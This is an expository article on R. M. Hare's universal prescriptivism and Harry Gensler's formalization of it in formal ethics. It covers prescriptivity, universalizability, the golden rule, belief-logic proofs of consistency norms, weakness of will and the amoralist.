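# Formal ethics of golden-rule consistency and universal prescriptivism

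## Universal prescriptivism and the logic needed to formalize it

Universal prescriptivism is a theory of what moral judgments are, developed by the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare over three books, starting in 1952. As Price explains in *Hare, Richard Mervyn (1919–2002)* (2018), it holds that moral statements differ from factual ones because they prescribe conduct, and from simple imperatives because they invoke principles that apply to all similar cases. The American logician Harry Gensler later expressed both features in logical symbols and derived from them a version of the golden rule, the precept that one should treat others as one wants to be treated. Gensler called the subject formal ethics.

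In *Introduction to Logic*, Gensler (2017) asks what is inconsistent about stealing your neighbour Detra's bicycle if you would object to someone stealing yours in the same situation. Your act clashes with your attitude, because you take the bicycle but object to the same taking when you imagine it done to you. Your beliefs don't contradict each other, since it can all be true that the bicycle is Detra's, that you want it and that you would hate to lose your own.

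Gensler uses moral beliefs to connect stealing a bicycle with consenting to the theft of your own. If you live by your moral beliefs, you won't steal the bicycle unless you think stealing it is all right. If you judge similar cases alike, you won't think that unless you also think it would be all right for someone to steal yours in the same situation. If you live by that belief too, you consent to the theft of your bicycle in that situation. So if you steal the bicycle but don't consent to the theft of your own, you have failed to live by a moral belief or to judge similar cases alike. The first and third steps rest on Hare's claim that moral judgments prescribe, and the second rests on the claim that they are universal.

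### Prescriptivity

Hare began from emotivism, the view that moral talk mainly expresses the speaker's feelings or influences other people's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare accepted that there are no moral facts in any robust sense, but thought emotivists had confused what a speaker does in saying something, such as telling someone to return a bicycle, with what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as getting them to return it. Hare also took from lectures and articles on Kant the idea that imperatives are subject to reason, so that one command can follow from others much as one statement can.

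Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952) defines a statement as prescriptive if it entails at least one imperative, with the help of factual premises where necessary. For example, "You ought to return the bicycle" entails "Return the bicycle". Someone who sincerely accepts an imperative addressed to themselves, and thinks they can carry it out, intends to carry it out. The definition also supports David Hume's thesis that no "ought" follows from an "is". If facts alone entail no imperative, and every "ought" entails one, then facts alone entail no "ought". A decision therefore usually has two parts, a principle such as "Never say what is false" and a statement of what one would in fact be doing. Hare compares these to the premises of Aristotle's practical syllogism.

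The usual first objection is that people often admit they ought to do something and then don't even try. Hare's early answer was that such people are either psychologically unable to act or are using "ought" in a weakened sense that no longer prescribes. He returned to the problem in 1963 and in 1992, when he conceded that different things go wrong in different cases. The objection is less of a problem for Gensler's use of the idea, which requires only that it be inconsistent to accept "You ought to do it, but don't", and people can be inconsistent. Even this holds only for an "ought" that takes all considerations into account, so it is consistent to say "By company policy you ought to wear a tie, but don't".

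A more technical objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most serious, goes back to Peter Geach, who drew on Gottlob Frege. Moral judgments can sit inside an "if" clause, as in "If it is wrong to steal, it is wrong to help a thief". Imperatives can't, since "If don't steal, ..." is ungrammatical, so it is hard to see how a moral judgment could have an imperative as part of its meaning. Hare answered that a conditional of this kind works less like a statement than like a licence to pass from one prescription to another. Hare later distinguished the sign that a sentence is in the imperative mood from the sign that the speaker is actually issuing the imperative. Philosophers still argue over how to repair that answer, but Gensler's system doesn't depend on the outcome, because it keeps only the entailment from "ought" to the imperative and leaves out Hare's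 account of what moral language is for. Gensler thinks moral judgments are true or false, but adds that readers who disagree could rephrase the explanations.

### Universalizability

Under Hare's second property, a speaker who calls an act wrong must also call wrong every act that is exactly like it, or like it in the relevant respects. Hare derived this from the fact that moral words carry some descriptive meaning. An act is good or bad because of other features it has, and the rules linking those features to the moral word are universal. It makes no sense to say that two acts are alike in every other way but that one is good and the other isn't. Hare repeated the point in 1991, in a passage that Value Criterion's *Universal Prescriptivism True* reproduces, saying that people contradict themselves if they say a person ought to do something while allowing an exactly similar case in which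 an exactly similar person ought not to.

Hare distinguished universality from generality in a paper of the mid-1950s. A principle is universal if it refers to no individuals, and general to the degree that it covers a wide class of acts. "Always tell the truth", "Always give true evidence" and "Always give true evidence on oath" are increasingly specific, but all three are universal. "Nobody may take Detra's bicycle" isn't universal, however many people it applies to, because it names Detra. "Nobody who owns two bicycles may take the only bicycle of a neighbour who needs it to get to work" is narrow but still universal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare's clarity about this distinction is his most important indisputable contribution.

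The distinction means universalizability doesn't force anyone to live by crude rules. It also seems to open a loophole, since a thief could add conditions to a permission to steal until it fits only the thief. Hare replied, as LeMasters recounts in *Hare on Universalizability*, by imagining an identical case with the roles reversed. Every condition the thief listed now describes someone else, and the thief has to give it the same weight in that case.

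*Freedom and Reason* (1963) applies universalizability and prescriptivity to an example about debt. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors have their debtors jailed. If B simply decides to jail A, Hare has no argument against it. But if B says "I ought to put A into prison", universalizability commits B to a principle, roughly that creditors ought to jail debtors who won't pay, and the principle implies that C ought to jail B. By prescriptivity, accepting that judgment means accepting "Let C put me into prison", which B can't sincerely do because B hates the prospect. So B has to withdraw the original judgment.

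B needn't actually owe anyone anything. B only has to imagine being in A's position, and fear of what C might really do plays no part. Hare asks what B says now about the imagined case, not what B would say if B were in it, since B's present opinion about the real case can conflict only with another opinion B holds now.

Besides logic, this argument depends on the facts, B's dislike of prison, and enough imagination to take A's place seriously. Given these, B can't say "I ought to jail A", but the argument doesn't require B to say "I ought not to", and B can escape it altogether by making no moral judgment. A "fanatic" who would go to jail for the principle also escapes. Gensler is stricter with the person who declines to judge. The first step of the bicycle argument treats it as inconsistent to steal without believing that the theft is all right, so a thief can't escape by making no moral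 judgment.

Alasdair MacIntyre, an early critic, thought the universal part of Hare's theory was too strong. He used the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's wartime student, who was torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. MacIntyre argued that the student could decide that one course was right for him while leaving others free to choose differently. Similarly, a pacifist might say "I ought not to fight" and refuse, on moral grounds, to prescribe this for anyone else. MacIntyre thought Hare had mistaken the logic of one morality, a liberal one that judges everybody by the same standard, for the logic of all morality. Don Locke, another early critic, thought the universal thesis was nearly empty, because cases are alike unless they differ, and people always differ somehow. He also replied to MacIntyre that the student can think another person's choice wrong without blaming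 them for it.

Locke's answer works for the pacifist who merely withholds blame, but not for one who thinks that the same act, in the same circumstances, is wrong for one person and fine for another. Hare can only insist that the second pacifist isn't using "ought" morally. MacIntyre's best remark may be that we accuse people of moral inconsistency without finding what they say meaningless. Gensler allows for this by using universalizability as a premise and deliberately not proving that a breach of it is self-contradictory. Hare would have half agreed that the thesis is trivial. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) maintained that it is a logical thesis and that nothing substantially moral follows from it. The debtor is in trouble because of the thesis together with prescriptivity and a hatred of prison.

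In the third book, *Moral Thinking*, Hare (1981) built a full account of moral argument from the logical theses of the first two. A speaker who wonders whether to accept an "ought" must ask whether they can prescribe that everyone act that way, whatever position the speaker might occupy. Hare argued that the word "I" implies no fixed set of characteristics, so "whatever position" includes the position of every person affected, and that imagining being one of them already gives that person's preferences some weight. Hare then derived a form of utilitarianism, a much bolder step than anything Gensler's system requires.

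### The difference from Kant

Hare meant his view to resemble Immanuel Kant's, but Kant used universality to test acts. His test applies to a maxim, the principle on which an agent acts, which includes the act, the circumstances and the purpose: "When I need a bicycle and can't afford one, I will steal one to get about." A maxim produces a contradiction in conception if a person cannot coherently conceive of a world in which everyone follows it as a law. It produces a contradiction in the will if a person can conceive of such a world, but willing it would conflict with something else they will. A person may not act on a maxim that produces either contradiction.

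Hare's universalizability, by contrast, is part of the logic of the word "ought" and determines only which judgments are consistent with each other. "Creditors ought to jail their debtors" is as universal as "Creditors ought to forgive their debtors", so logic alone doesn't settle which to accept. B gives up the first because of B's own aversion to jail. For Kant, the problem comes from the maxim itself or from what any rational agent must will, and an agent's personal likes and dislikes are not supposed to decide the matter.

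### Gensler's project

Gensler set out the formal theory in a chapter of the textbook *Symbolic Logic: Classical and Advanced Systems* (1990), defended it at length in *Formal Ethics* (1996), and treated it more briefly in *Introduction to Logic* (third edition, 2017). *Formal Ethics* is modelled on formal logic and inspired by Kant and Hare. It begins with consistency among beliefs, then covers conscientiousness (keeping one's acts, resolutions and wishes in line with one's moral beliefs), impartiality, the golden rule and a principle of universal law.

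A formal ethical principle, in this usage, is one we can state with logical vocabulary and variables for any person and any act. "Don't steal" has content and so isn't formal. "Don't believe that you ought to do something without acting to do it" is formal, because "something" can be anything. Logic is general in the same way, since it can show that a conclusion follows without showing that the premises are true.

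The theory's principles state necessary but not sufficient conditions of sound moral thinking. Gensler names factual understanding and imagination alongside consistency as the main elements of practical reason, and says that consistency "isn't everything". A person can satisfy every formal principle and still act badly out of ignorance. Because the theory is modest in this way, a Kantian, a utilitarian and someone who grounds morality in God's will could each accept its principles for their own reasons.

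### The notation

Gensler's symbols extend ordinary logic. The connectives are ∼ ("not"), • ("and"), ∨ ("or") and ⊃ ("if ... then"). Gensler marks an imperative by underlining a letter; in plain type, an exclamation mark replaces the underline. Below, S means "you steal" and T means "you take something". For a person x, Sx means "x steals" and Tx means "x takes something".

| Symbol | Meaning | Example | Translation |
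|---|---|---|---|
| (x) | for all x | (x)(Sx ⊃ Tx) | Everyone who steals takes something. |
| (∃x) | for some x | (∃x)Sx | Someone steals. |
| □ | it is necessary that | □(S ⊃ T) | Necessarily, if you steal, you take something. |
| ◇ | it is possible that | ◇S | It is possible that you steal. |
| ! | do | !S | Steal. |
| O | ought | O∼!S | You ought not to steal. |
| R | all right | R!S | It is all right for you to steal. |

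When an act has a victim, the agent's letter comes before the victim's. Sux means "you steal from X" and Sxu means "X steals from you", so swapping u and x reverses the roles.

Necessity and possibility here are logical. A possible world is a consistent description of how things might be, and the actual world is the description that happens to be true. □A means that A is true in every possible world, and ◇A means that A is true in at least one. The position of the box affects a sentence's meaning. "If you're a bachelor, you must be unmarried" is true as □(B ⊃ U), because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. Read as (B ⊃ □U), it implies that if you're a bachelor, there is no possible world in which you are married.

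Imperative logic must distinguish S ("You are stealing") from !S ("Steal"), since "You are stealing, but don't" is consistent. Imperatives also aren't true or false, so the usual definition of a valid argument, that the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false, doesn't apply to them. One simple substitute, which Hare discussed as a "logic of satisfaction", says that an imperative follows if nobody could satisfy the premises without satisfying it too. This gives wrong results when extended to arguments that mix facts and commands, such as "If you get 100 percent, then celebrate; get 100 percent; so celebrate." Anyone who complies with both premises will celebrate, but a student who has only been told to get 100 percent shouldn't celebrate before seeing the result. Gensler instead calls an argument valid when it is inconsistent to combine the premises with the denial of the conclusion.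 In symbols, the premises are (G ⊃ !C) and !G, and !C doesn't follow because deriving it from the conditional requires the fact G, while the premises supply only the command !G.

O and R attach to imperatives for a related reason. Let Kx mean "x kills" and Px mean "x repents". O(∃x)(Kx • !Px) means that some who kill ought to repent, while O(∃x)(!Kx • Px) means that some who repent ought to kill. Without the exclamation marks, the two formulas would be identical, and the logic would have no way to distinguish a demand for repentance from a demand for killing.

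Possible worlds can define "ought" and "all right", just as they define necessity and possibility, if a world may contain imperatives as well as statements. A deontic world contains all the actual facts plus a set of imperatives that one may permissibly carry out together. O!A ("A ought to be done") means that !A is in every deontic world, and R!A ("A is all right") means that !A is in at least one. Gensler's example is a teacher with a class at eight who ought to be up before seven. "Get up before seven" is in all the deontic worlds, "Get up at 6:45" is in some of them, and "Get up at 6:30" is in others. So two acts can each be permissible without being permissible together. For example, it may be all right to marry Ann and all right to marry Beth, but not to marry both.

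Prescriptivity now fits on one line, which Gensler calls Hare's Law:

□(O!A ⊃ !A)

In a proof, the law lets a reasoner who has O!A write !A in the actual world as well as in the deontic worlds. Some philosophers reject the law, and Gensler's rules accommodate them by confining !A to the deontic worlds. From "You ought to return the bicycle", a reasoner who rejects the law can still derive what every permissible course of action includes, but cannot derive "Return the bicycle".

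## Consistency between what one believes, wills and does

By Hare's Law, "You ought to return the bicycle" entails "Return the bicycle". This is a relation between sentences, but the bicycle argument requires a claim about people, that someone who accepts the first sentence and keeps the bicycle is inconsistent. To reach this claim, Gensler uses a belief logic, set out in *Introduction to Logic*. It adds a colon to the notation, so that u:A means "you believe A". Putting an exclamation mark in front turns this into an instruction, so !u:A means "Believe A".

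### Three approaches to belief

Very little follows from the fact that someone believes something, so such facts give a logic of belief little to build on. For example, "You believe A, so you don't believe not-A" is invalid, because people often hold contradictory beliefs. Gensler mentions beginning ethics students who write that no duty binds everyone and conclude that everyone ought to respect other people's values.

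A second approach describes ideal believers, who are completely consistent. This means that their beliefs don't contradict each other and that they believe everything that follows from those beliefs. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) takes roughly this approach. If we add the premise that you are completely consistent, the inference about A and not-A becomes valid. No one is completely consistent, but the premise lets a logician work out what an ideal believer would believe.

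Gensler agrees that the logic can describe a perfectly consistent person, but prefers to derive imperatives, such as "Don't combine believing A with believing not-A". The golden rule is meant to guide people who may well be inconsistent, and such a description gives a thief no instruction to change. Deriving imperatives requires the extra assumption that one ought to be consistent, which Gensler builds into the rules and doesn't claim to prove.

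### Belief worlds

A belief policy is a set of instructions about what a person is to believe and not to believe. In one of Gensler's examples, the person is to believe that Michigan will play and be neutral about whether Michigan will win. A belief world is a possible world that contains everything the person is to believe under the policy, and it can contain other things too. In the Michigan example, Michigan plays in all the person's belief worlds but wins in only some of them.

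Two rules connect instructions with belief worlds:

- **B+**: from !u:A ("Believe A"), write A in any of your belief worlds.
- **B–**: from ∼!u:A ("Don't believe A"), write ∼A in a new belief world.

B+ covers the demand that beliefs not contradict each other. If the things you are to believe can't all be true together, they produce a contradiction in some belief world, and the policy of believing them is bad.

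B– covers the demand to accept what follows from your beliefs. If you are not to believe A, there should be some consistent world in which everything you are to believe is true and A is false. If no such world exists, A follows from the things you are to believe, and you would be accepting them without accepting their consequence. Each application of B– must use a new world. Otherwise, if someone is neutral and believes neither A nor ∼A, the rule would put both ∼A and A in the same world, and neutrality would look like a contradiction.

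The simplest proof uses only B+. To prove "Don't combine believing A with believing not-A", we assume the opposite and look for a contradiction. In the table, "u" names one of your belief worlds.

| Line | World | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | actual | (!u:A • !u:∼A) | assumption: believe A and believe not-A |
| 2 | actual | !u:A | from 1 |
| 3 | actual | !u:∼A | from 1 |
| 4 | u | A | from 2, by B+ |
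| 5 | u | ∼A | from 3, by B+ |
| 6 | actual | ∼(!u:A • !u:∼A) | 4 contradicts 5, so reject 1 |

The second proof needs both rules. It establishes "Don't combine believing A-and-B with not believing A".

| Line | World | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | actual | (!u:(A • B) • ∼!u:A) | assumption: believe A-and-B, but don't believe A |
| 2 | actual | !u:(A • B) | from 1 |
| 3 | actual | ∼!u:A | from 1 |
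| 4 | u | ∼A | from 3, by B– |
| 5 | u | (A • B) | from 2, by B+ |
| 6 | u | A | from 5 |
| 7 | actual | ∼(!u:(A • B) • ∼!u:A) | 4 contradicts 6, so reject 1 |

B– comes before B+ because B– has to open a new world, while B+ can write in one that is already there.

These proofs differ from ordinary proofs by contradiction in their last step. "Believe A and believe not-A" is bad advice, but someone could give it, and someone could even follow it. We reject line 1 because it prescribes inconsistent believing and the system is built on the assumption that one ought to be consistent. Gensler restricts the rules so that nobody can put □ in front of the result. The norms of belief logic are therefore not logical truths, and the system contains no further proof that a person who doesn't care about consistency should care about it.

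### Why the norms forbid only combinations

Suppose you believe that Detra's bicycle is in the street and that every bicycle in the street is locked. Call this premise P. It entails C, that Detra's bicycle is locked. But you have just seen it unlocked, so you don't believe C. Here are three pieces of advice you might get:

| Formula | Translation |
|---|---|
| (u:P ⊃ !u:C) | If you believe P, then believe C. |
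| (∼u:C ⊃ ∼!u:P) | If you don't believe C, then don't believe P. |
| ∼(!u:P • ∼!u:C) | Don't combine believing P with not believing C. |

You are violating all of them. Following the first would mean believing that the bicycle is locked when you can see that it isn't. Giving up P is right here, but "If you don't believe C, then don't believe P" would be bad advice if P were well supported and you were rejecting C out of stubbornness. The don't-combine form is correct in both cases because you still have to work out which attitude is at fault.

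The difference comes from where the exclamation marks are. An if-then norm gives an instruction that applies once some fact about you holds. A don't-combine norm contains only instructions, so no fact about what you believe can trigger one half of it. Gensler's example is a driver pressing the accelerator and the brake at once. "If you're accelerating, don't brake" is dangerous advice when there is a car ahead, whereas "Don't combine accelerating with braking" leaves the driver free to stop accelerating and brake.

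The if-then form also cannot be proved with these rules. To derive (u:P ⊃ !u:C) from □(P ⊃ C), we assume that you believe P but are not to believe C, and look for a contradiction. By B–, ∼C goes into a belief world, and since P entails C, ∼P goes there too. A contradiction would require P in that world, but B+ applies only to the instruction !u:P, and we have only the fact u:P.

The form of the principle matters even more for conscience. Gensler's *Formal Ethics* tests formal principles by looking for absurd instances. "Follow your conscience" has such instances if it means "If you believe you ought to do something, do it," because it then requires someone who believes they ought to commit mass murder to commit it. "Don't combine believing that you ought to commit mass murder with not committing it" has no such result, since the person can comply by dropping the belief. Sometimes the act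 is fine and the belief is mistaken, as when someone treats people of another race fairly while believing that this is wrong.

### From believing to willing

So far the logic covers only beliefs. Gensler extends it to the will by treating willing as accepting an imperative, just as believing is accepting a statement. If u:A means that you say "A is true" in your heart, u:!A means that you say "Let A be done". An exclamation mark after the colon makes a formula about willing, and one before the person's letter makes it an instruction. With A for "you hit the ball":

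| Formula | Translation |
|---|---|
| u:A | You believe that you'll hit the ball. |
| u:!A | You act to hit the ball. |
| !u:A | Believe that you'll hit the ball. |
| !u:!A | Act to hit the ball. |

The English verb for accepting an imperative depends on whose act it is and when. If the act is yours to do now, accepting the imperative means acting, or at least trying to. If it is yours to do later, it means resolving to act, and if it is someone else's, it means wanting them to do it. Gensler means wanting all things considered, so a passing urge doesn't count. In this sense you can't want to get out of bed right now and make no attempt, though you can want to and fail because someone has tied you down.

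Belief logic can prove conscientiousness principles without new rules. The following proof shows that thinking an act wrong is inconsistent with acting to do it. As before, Au means "you do A".

| Line | World | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | actual | (!u:O∼!Au • !u:!Au) | assumption: believe A is wrong, and act to do it |
| 2 | u | O∼!Au | first half of 1, by B+ |
| 3 | u | !Au | second half of 1, by B+ |
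| 4 | u | ∼!Au | from 2, by Hare's Law |
| 5 | actual | ∼(!u:O∼!Au • !u:!Au) | 3 contradicts 4, so reject 1 |

Line 4 uses prescriptivity. Without prescriptivity, the moral judgment and the imperative in the belief world would have no logical connection.

The conclusion concerns what you try to do, not what you happen to do. Someone who thinks it wrong to step on a neighbour's flowers but does so by accident isn't being inconsistent. A pacifist friend of Gensler's relied on this distinction when a draft board asked whether he would kill if that were the only way to save his family. He answered that he didn't know, since he might lose control, but that he now firmly resolved not to. To be consistent with "It's wrong for anyone to kill", he only has to resolve not to kill; he doesn't have to predict that he will keep the resolution.

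Similar proofs cover wishes about other people ("Don't think it wrong for Bob to do something and still want Bob to do it") and a version of "Practice what you preach" that forbids believing everyone ought to do something without acting to do it yourself or resolving to do so. We can also turn the imperatives into "ought" judgments. To prove that you *ought* not to combine thinking an act wrong with doing it, we assume that the combination is all right. Then some deontic world contains the instructions to believe and to act, and the belief world built from those instructions contains the same contradiction as before.

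A less obvious result is that acting commits you to believing that your act is all right.

| Line | World | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | actual | (!u:!Au • ∼!u:R!Au) | assumption: act to do A, but don't believe A is all right |
| 2 | u | ∼R!Au | second half of 1, by B– |
| 3 | u | !Au | first half of 1, by B+ |
| 4 | u | O∼!Au | from 2, since what isn't all right ought not to be done |
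| 5 | u | ∼!Au | from 4, by Hare's Law |
| 6 | actual | ∼(!u:!Au • ∼!u:R!Au) | 3 contradicts 5, so reject 1 |

This requirement is the first step of the bicycle argument. It is stronger than the ban on doing what you think is wrong, which a thief with no opinion about stealing satisfies. The proof gets the extra strength from B–, which requires you to accept whatever follows from what you accept. By Hare's Law, "Do A" entails "A is all right", so if you accept the first, you must accept the second.

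The same method doesn't show that you must believe your act *obligatory*, and it shouldn't, since some acts, such as a walk in the park, are optional. Suppose you take the walk without believing that you ought to. The belief world then contains "Take the walk" and "It's all right not to take it". Because of the permission, "Don't take it" is in one of the deontic worlds that depend on your belief world. Imperatives don't carry over from one world to another, so it doesn't contradict "Take the walk".

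Ends-means consistency works without any moral beliefs at all. Let E mean "you become a doctor", M "you study", and N "you need to study to become a doctor". The premise is that "Become a doctor" entails "If you need to study to become a doctor, study":

□(!E ⊃ (N ⊃ !M))

Assume that you are to want to become a doctor and believe that this takes study, without acting to study. B– puts ∼!M in a belief world, and B+ adds !E and N. Since the premise is necessary, it holds in that world, and with !E and N it gives !M, which contradicts ∼!M. So you shouldn't combine the three attitudes. You can study, decide that you don't want to be a doctor, or find out that your belief about needing to study was wrong. The if-then version, "If you want the end and think it requires the means, take the means", would imply that a poisoner should buy poison.

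### Shortism

Gensler applies these norms to prejudice using shortism, an invented doctrine that people ought to beat up everyone who is short, just because they are short. Suppose a tall man accepts shortism. It entails that if he were short, people ought to beat him up, so consistency among beliefs commits him to that judgment. Conscientiousness then commits him to wanting people to beat him up if he were short. He almost certainly doesn't want that, so he can't consistently accept shortism unless his wishes change.

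Shortism covers imaginary cases, which matters because in ordinary logic "If I am short, people ought to beat me up" is true of any tall man, since he isn't short. He could therefore accept it without agreeing that people ought to beat him up if he were short. The phrase "just because they are short" prevents this by making height the whole reason for the beating, whoever is short. Gensler later adds a symbol, ■, meaning "in every actual or hypothetical case", to express such claims.

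Some tests of a principle don't need an imaginary case. Someone who believes that the state ought to execute all murderers must also want it to execute their friend if the friend is a murderer, and for all they know, the friend might be one.

To be consistent, the shortist must either give up the doctrine or come to want the beating. Gensler expects most people to give up the doctrine once they know how it feels to be beaten for one's height, imagine this vividly, and see that they learned their hostility from the people who raised them. The proof can't guarantee this psychological prediction, but it does show that a shortist who keeps both the doctrine and the ordinary dislike of being hit is inconsistent. The argument uses only premises the shortist already holds, so it doesn't have to assume that short people matter.

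### Weakness of will and the amoralist

Most of these results depend on Hare's Law, which ordinary human failings might refute. *Freedom and Temptation* quotes a passage of Plato's *Protagoras* in which Socrates denies that one of these failings exists, claiming that nobody willingly pursues what they think evil. If that were true, a norm against doing what you think wrong would be pointless, because nobody could break it.

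Gensler's system doesn't need anything so optimistic. Compare these two formulas:

□(O!Au ⊃ !Au)

□(u:O!Au ⊃ u:!Au)

The first formula is Hare's Law. The second is the psychological claim that anyone who believes they ought to do A acts to do it. A smoker who sincerely thinks she ought to quit but lights another cigarette is a counterexample to the second but not to the first. She accepts a judgment without accepting what it entails, just as a student can accept the premises of a proof but not accept its conclusion.

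Philosophers disagree about whether weakness of will consists in acting against one's judgment. Harwood, in *For An Amoral, Dispositional Account of Weakness of Will*, calls this the standard analysis and rejects it, arguing that a person can be weak-willed by disposition without ever acting this way. Conscientiousness as Gensler defines it doesn't cover a mere disposition. Someone who resolves to do what they think right, and who would give in to temptation but never meets any, has broken none of its norms. That seems acceptable for a theory of consistency, though it means that a person can pass every test in the system without having a strong character.

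The amoralist is a harder case, because an amoralist isn't struggling. Duits (2016), in *What Would a Deontic Logic of Internal Reasons Look Like?*, imagines two moral philosophers who can't swim, standing on the shore of a lake and trying to persuade an onlooker to save a drowning child. The onlooker agrees that the child has a right to life, that her death would distress her parents and that the rescue would be easy, but doesn't feel like saving her just now.

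Gensler's reply to the onlooker depends on what she has accepted. If she thinks that, all things considered, she ought to jump in, then staying on the shore is inconsistent with her belief. If she grants only the facts and the child's right, and draws no conclusion about what she ought to do, she hasn't yet contradicted herself. But by choosing to stay on the shore, she commits herself to believing that staying there is all right. She might readily accept this. To press her further, Gensler needs universalizability, which would commit her to the same verdict about a case in which she is the one drowning.

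The onlooker could also reject Hare's Law, and say that she ought to jump in but that this is no reason to tell her to. Gensler replies that only a weaker "ought", like the one in the company's tie rule, can be accepted without accepting its imperative. But she can still say that morality requires the rescue and that, all things considered, she ought to please herself. Hare's Law then applies to her second judgment and not to the moral one, which is the one the philosophers care about.

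Gensler also has a weaker principle for people who don't accept the entailment. It replaces □ with the operator for actual and hypothetical cases:

■(O!A ⊃ !A)

This amounts to the imperative "Whatever the case, if you ought to do A, do it", which a person can endorse or refuse and which makes no claim about what "ought" means. A philosopher who finds "You ought to, but don't" coherent can still endorse the imperative as a way to live. Once someone accepts it, B+ puts it in their belief world, and the proof of conscientiousness works as before. The proof does not apply to an amoralist who refuses the imperative, so a critic of the amoralist has to argue that people should live by their moral beliefs.

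Without either version, norms against contradictory beliefs and the requirement of ends-means consistency can still be proved, because their proofs never move from an "ought" to an imperative. The conscientiousness proofs fail, along with the claim that acting commits one to thinking the act all right, and the argument against shortism loses its last step.

Duits tries to answer the amoralist by starting from what the amoralist wants. The approach assumes internalism about reasons, the view that nothing is a reason for someone unless it connects with their motivation. Its central principle is that I ought to try to realise what I ultimately desire. Duits treats this principle as a source of duties to oneself and aims to derive duties to others from it by adding further assumptions.

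If the derivation works, the onlooker has a reason she can't dismiss as someone else's concern. But the principle has the if-then form that Gensler avoids. A person whose ultimate desire is cruel would have a duty to pursue that desire, at least unless other desires or the further assumptions ruled it out. Gensler's ends-means norm lets that person comply by giving up the desire.

### Limits on the duty to be consistent

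Gensler points out that "One ought to be consistent" is too simple, because "ought" implies "can" and people sometimes can't be consistent. Someone who has seen his wife's car explode may know that she was in it and that nobody could have survived, and still be unable for the moment to believe that she is dead. It would be absurd to accuse him of breaking a duty. An addict has the same excuse if he truly can't resist, but not if he could resist and doesn't try.

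Consistency can also do harm. If a villain will destroy the world unless you hold one inconsistent pair of beliefs, you should hold them. As the rules stand, the term *u* can refer to anything, so the system also implies that rocks and trees ought to be consistent.

Any belief also has infinitely many consequences. If you believe that it is raining, your belief entails that it is raining or Detra owns a bicycle, that it is raining or Detra owns two bicycles, and so on. B– forbids you to leave any of these out, but nobody can believe them all.

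Gensler adds a condition, Qu, to both rules, so that B+ and B– apply only when Qu holds. Qu holds if you are a person who is able to be consistent in the relevant ways, you grasp or should grasp the logical connections, and being consistent wouldn't have disastrous consequences. This handles all the cases above, but it requires judgments that aren't formal, such as whether a thief should have grasped what his beliefs imply or whether some result counts as a disaster.

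A lottery raises a different problem, which concerns what the norm demands rather than people's ability to meet it. Six people have equal chances, and one of them will win. It seems reasonable to believe of each person that they won't win, since the odds are five to one against. But B+ and B– together yield the norm that you shouldn't believe A and believe B without believing A-and-B. If you hold all six beliefs, applying this norm repeatedly requires you to believe that none of the six will win, which you know is false.

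Gensler isn't sure that it is reasonable to hold the six beliefs without their conjunction. If it is, we have to weaken the ideal to what he calls narrow consistency, which requires that any two things you accept be consistent with each other and that you accept whatever follows from any single one of them. In the proofs, this means limiting how often we can use B+ and B– in the same belief world, so that no contradiction depends on more than two of the person's attitudes.

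The conscientiousness proofs use only two elements, so they still work after the change. The ends-means proof uses three (the end, the belief about the means and the failure to act), so it needs an extra premise that you shouldn't accept the end and the belief separately without accepting them together. Gensler thinks such premises hold nearly everywhere outside lottery cases. *Introduction to Logic* therefore keeps the simple rules as its official system and uses the refinements only when the simple rules give a doubtful answer.

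## Universalizability written as a formula

To press the onlooker on the shore any further, Gensler needs universalizability, which Gensler counts among the few principles that nearly all moral philosophers accept. In symbols:

(R!A ⊃ (∃F)(F!A • ■(X)(FX ⊃ RX)))

If act A is all right, then it has some universal property F such that, in every actual or hypothetical case, any act with F is all right. A matching formula, with O ("ought") in place of R ("all right"), covers what ought to be done. It also covers wrong acts, since they ought not to be done.

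### Acts and universal properties

In these formulas, F, G and H stand for properties of acts, and a capital X stands for an act. A lowercase x still stands for a person. F!A means "Act A has property F". The exclamation mark shows only that A is something one can do, and F describes the act, not the command to do it. X needs no exclamation mark because it replaces a whole expression such as !A.

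The quantifier (∃F) means that some property, or combination of properties, makes the act all right, without specifying which. The property can be as simple as "keeps a promise" or too complicated for anyone to write down. Gensler allows for this too in *Formal Ethics*, which Kurumahmut (2025) translated into Turkish in *Harry J. Gensler'in "Formal Ethics" Adlı Eserinin Türkçeye Çevirisi, Tahkiki*. He holds that if you judge an act, you commit yourself to there being a principle behind your judgment, but you don't have to produce it. He adds that if you have no idea what the principle might be, you probably haven't thought much about the question.

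Suppose you are tempted to steal your neighbour Pat's new computer. Here are some properties of this possible act, most of them from Gensler's own list:

| Property of the act | Universal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong. | no | "wrong" is evaluative |
| It is a theft of Pat's computer. | no | "Pat" is a proper name |
| It is something I would be doing. | no | "I" is a pointer word |
| It is a theft of a new computer from a neighbour. | yes | |
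| The agent has blue eyes. | yes | |
| It would greatly distress the computer's owner. | yes | |

Having blue eyes counts as a universal property, even though hardly anyone thinks it matters to the morality of theft. The definition excludes certain ways of describing an act without specifying which descriptions are important.

Names are excluded because moral status shouldn't depend on who someone is, apart from what they are like. Rabinowicz (1979) explains in *Universalizability* that if one person has a duty to help another, the duty doesn't arise from their being those two individuals. A description without names may still fit only one person, as "the player with the most rushing yards in football" once fitted Walter Payton. Gowans (2013) gives an example in *Universalizability*: someone who judges that Joe is musically gifted because the Juilliard School accepted him is committed to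 saying the same, in normal conditions, of any other music student Juilliard accepts. This general judgment still names the school. To get a universal property in Gensler's sense, we would also have to replace "Juilliard" with the features of the school that make acceptance there a sign of talent.

Excluding pointer words still allows special duties, such as your duty to your own children, because your act also has the universal property of being a parent's help to that parent's own child. You can favour your children as long as you accept that other parents may favour theirs in similar cases. *Non-consequentialism and Universalizability* goes further, claiming that people who accept such reasons must treat even the conclusion "I ought to do this" as having force only for the person who draws it.

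Gensler's "ought" isn't relative in this way. Suppose two parents have one life jacket between them. If each ought, all things considered, to put it on their own child, then every set of imperatives that people may permissibly carry out together has to include both imperatives. But the parents can't carry out both. Someone using Gensler's logic can therefore say that it is all right for either parent to take the jacket, but not that both ought to.

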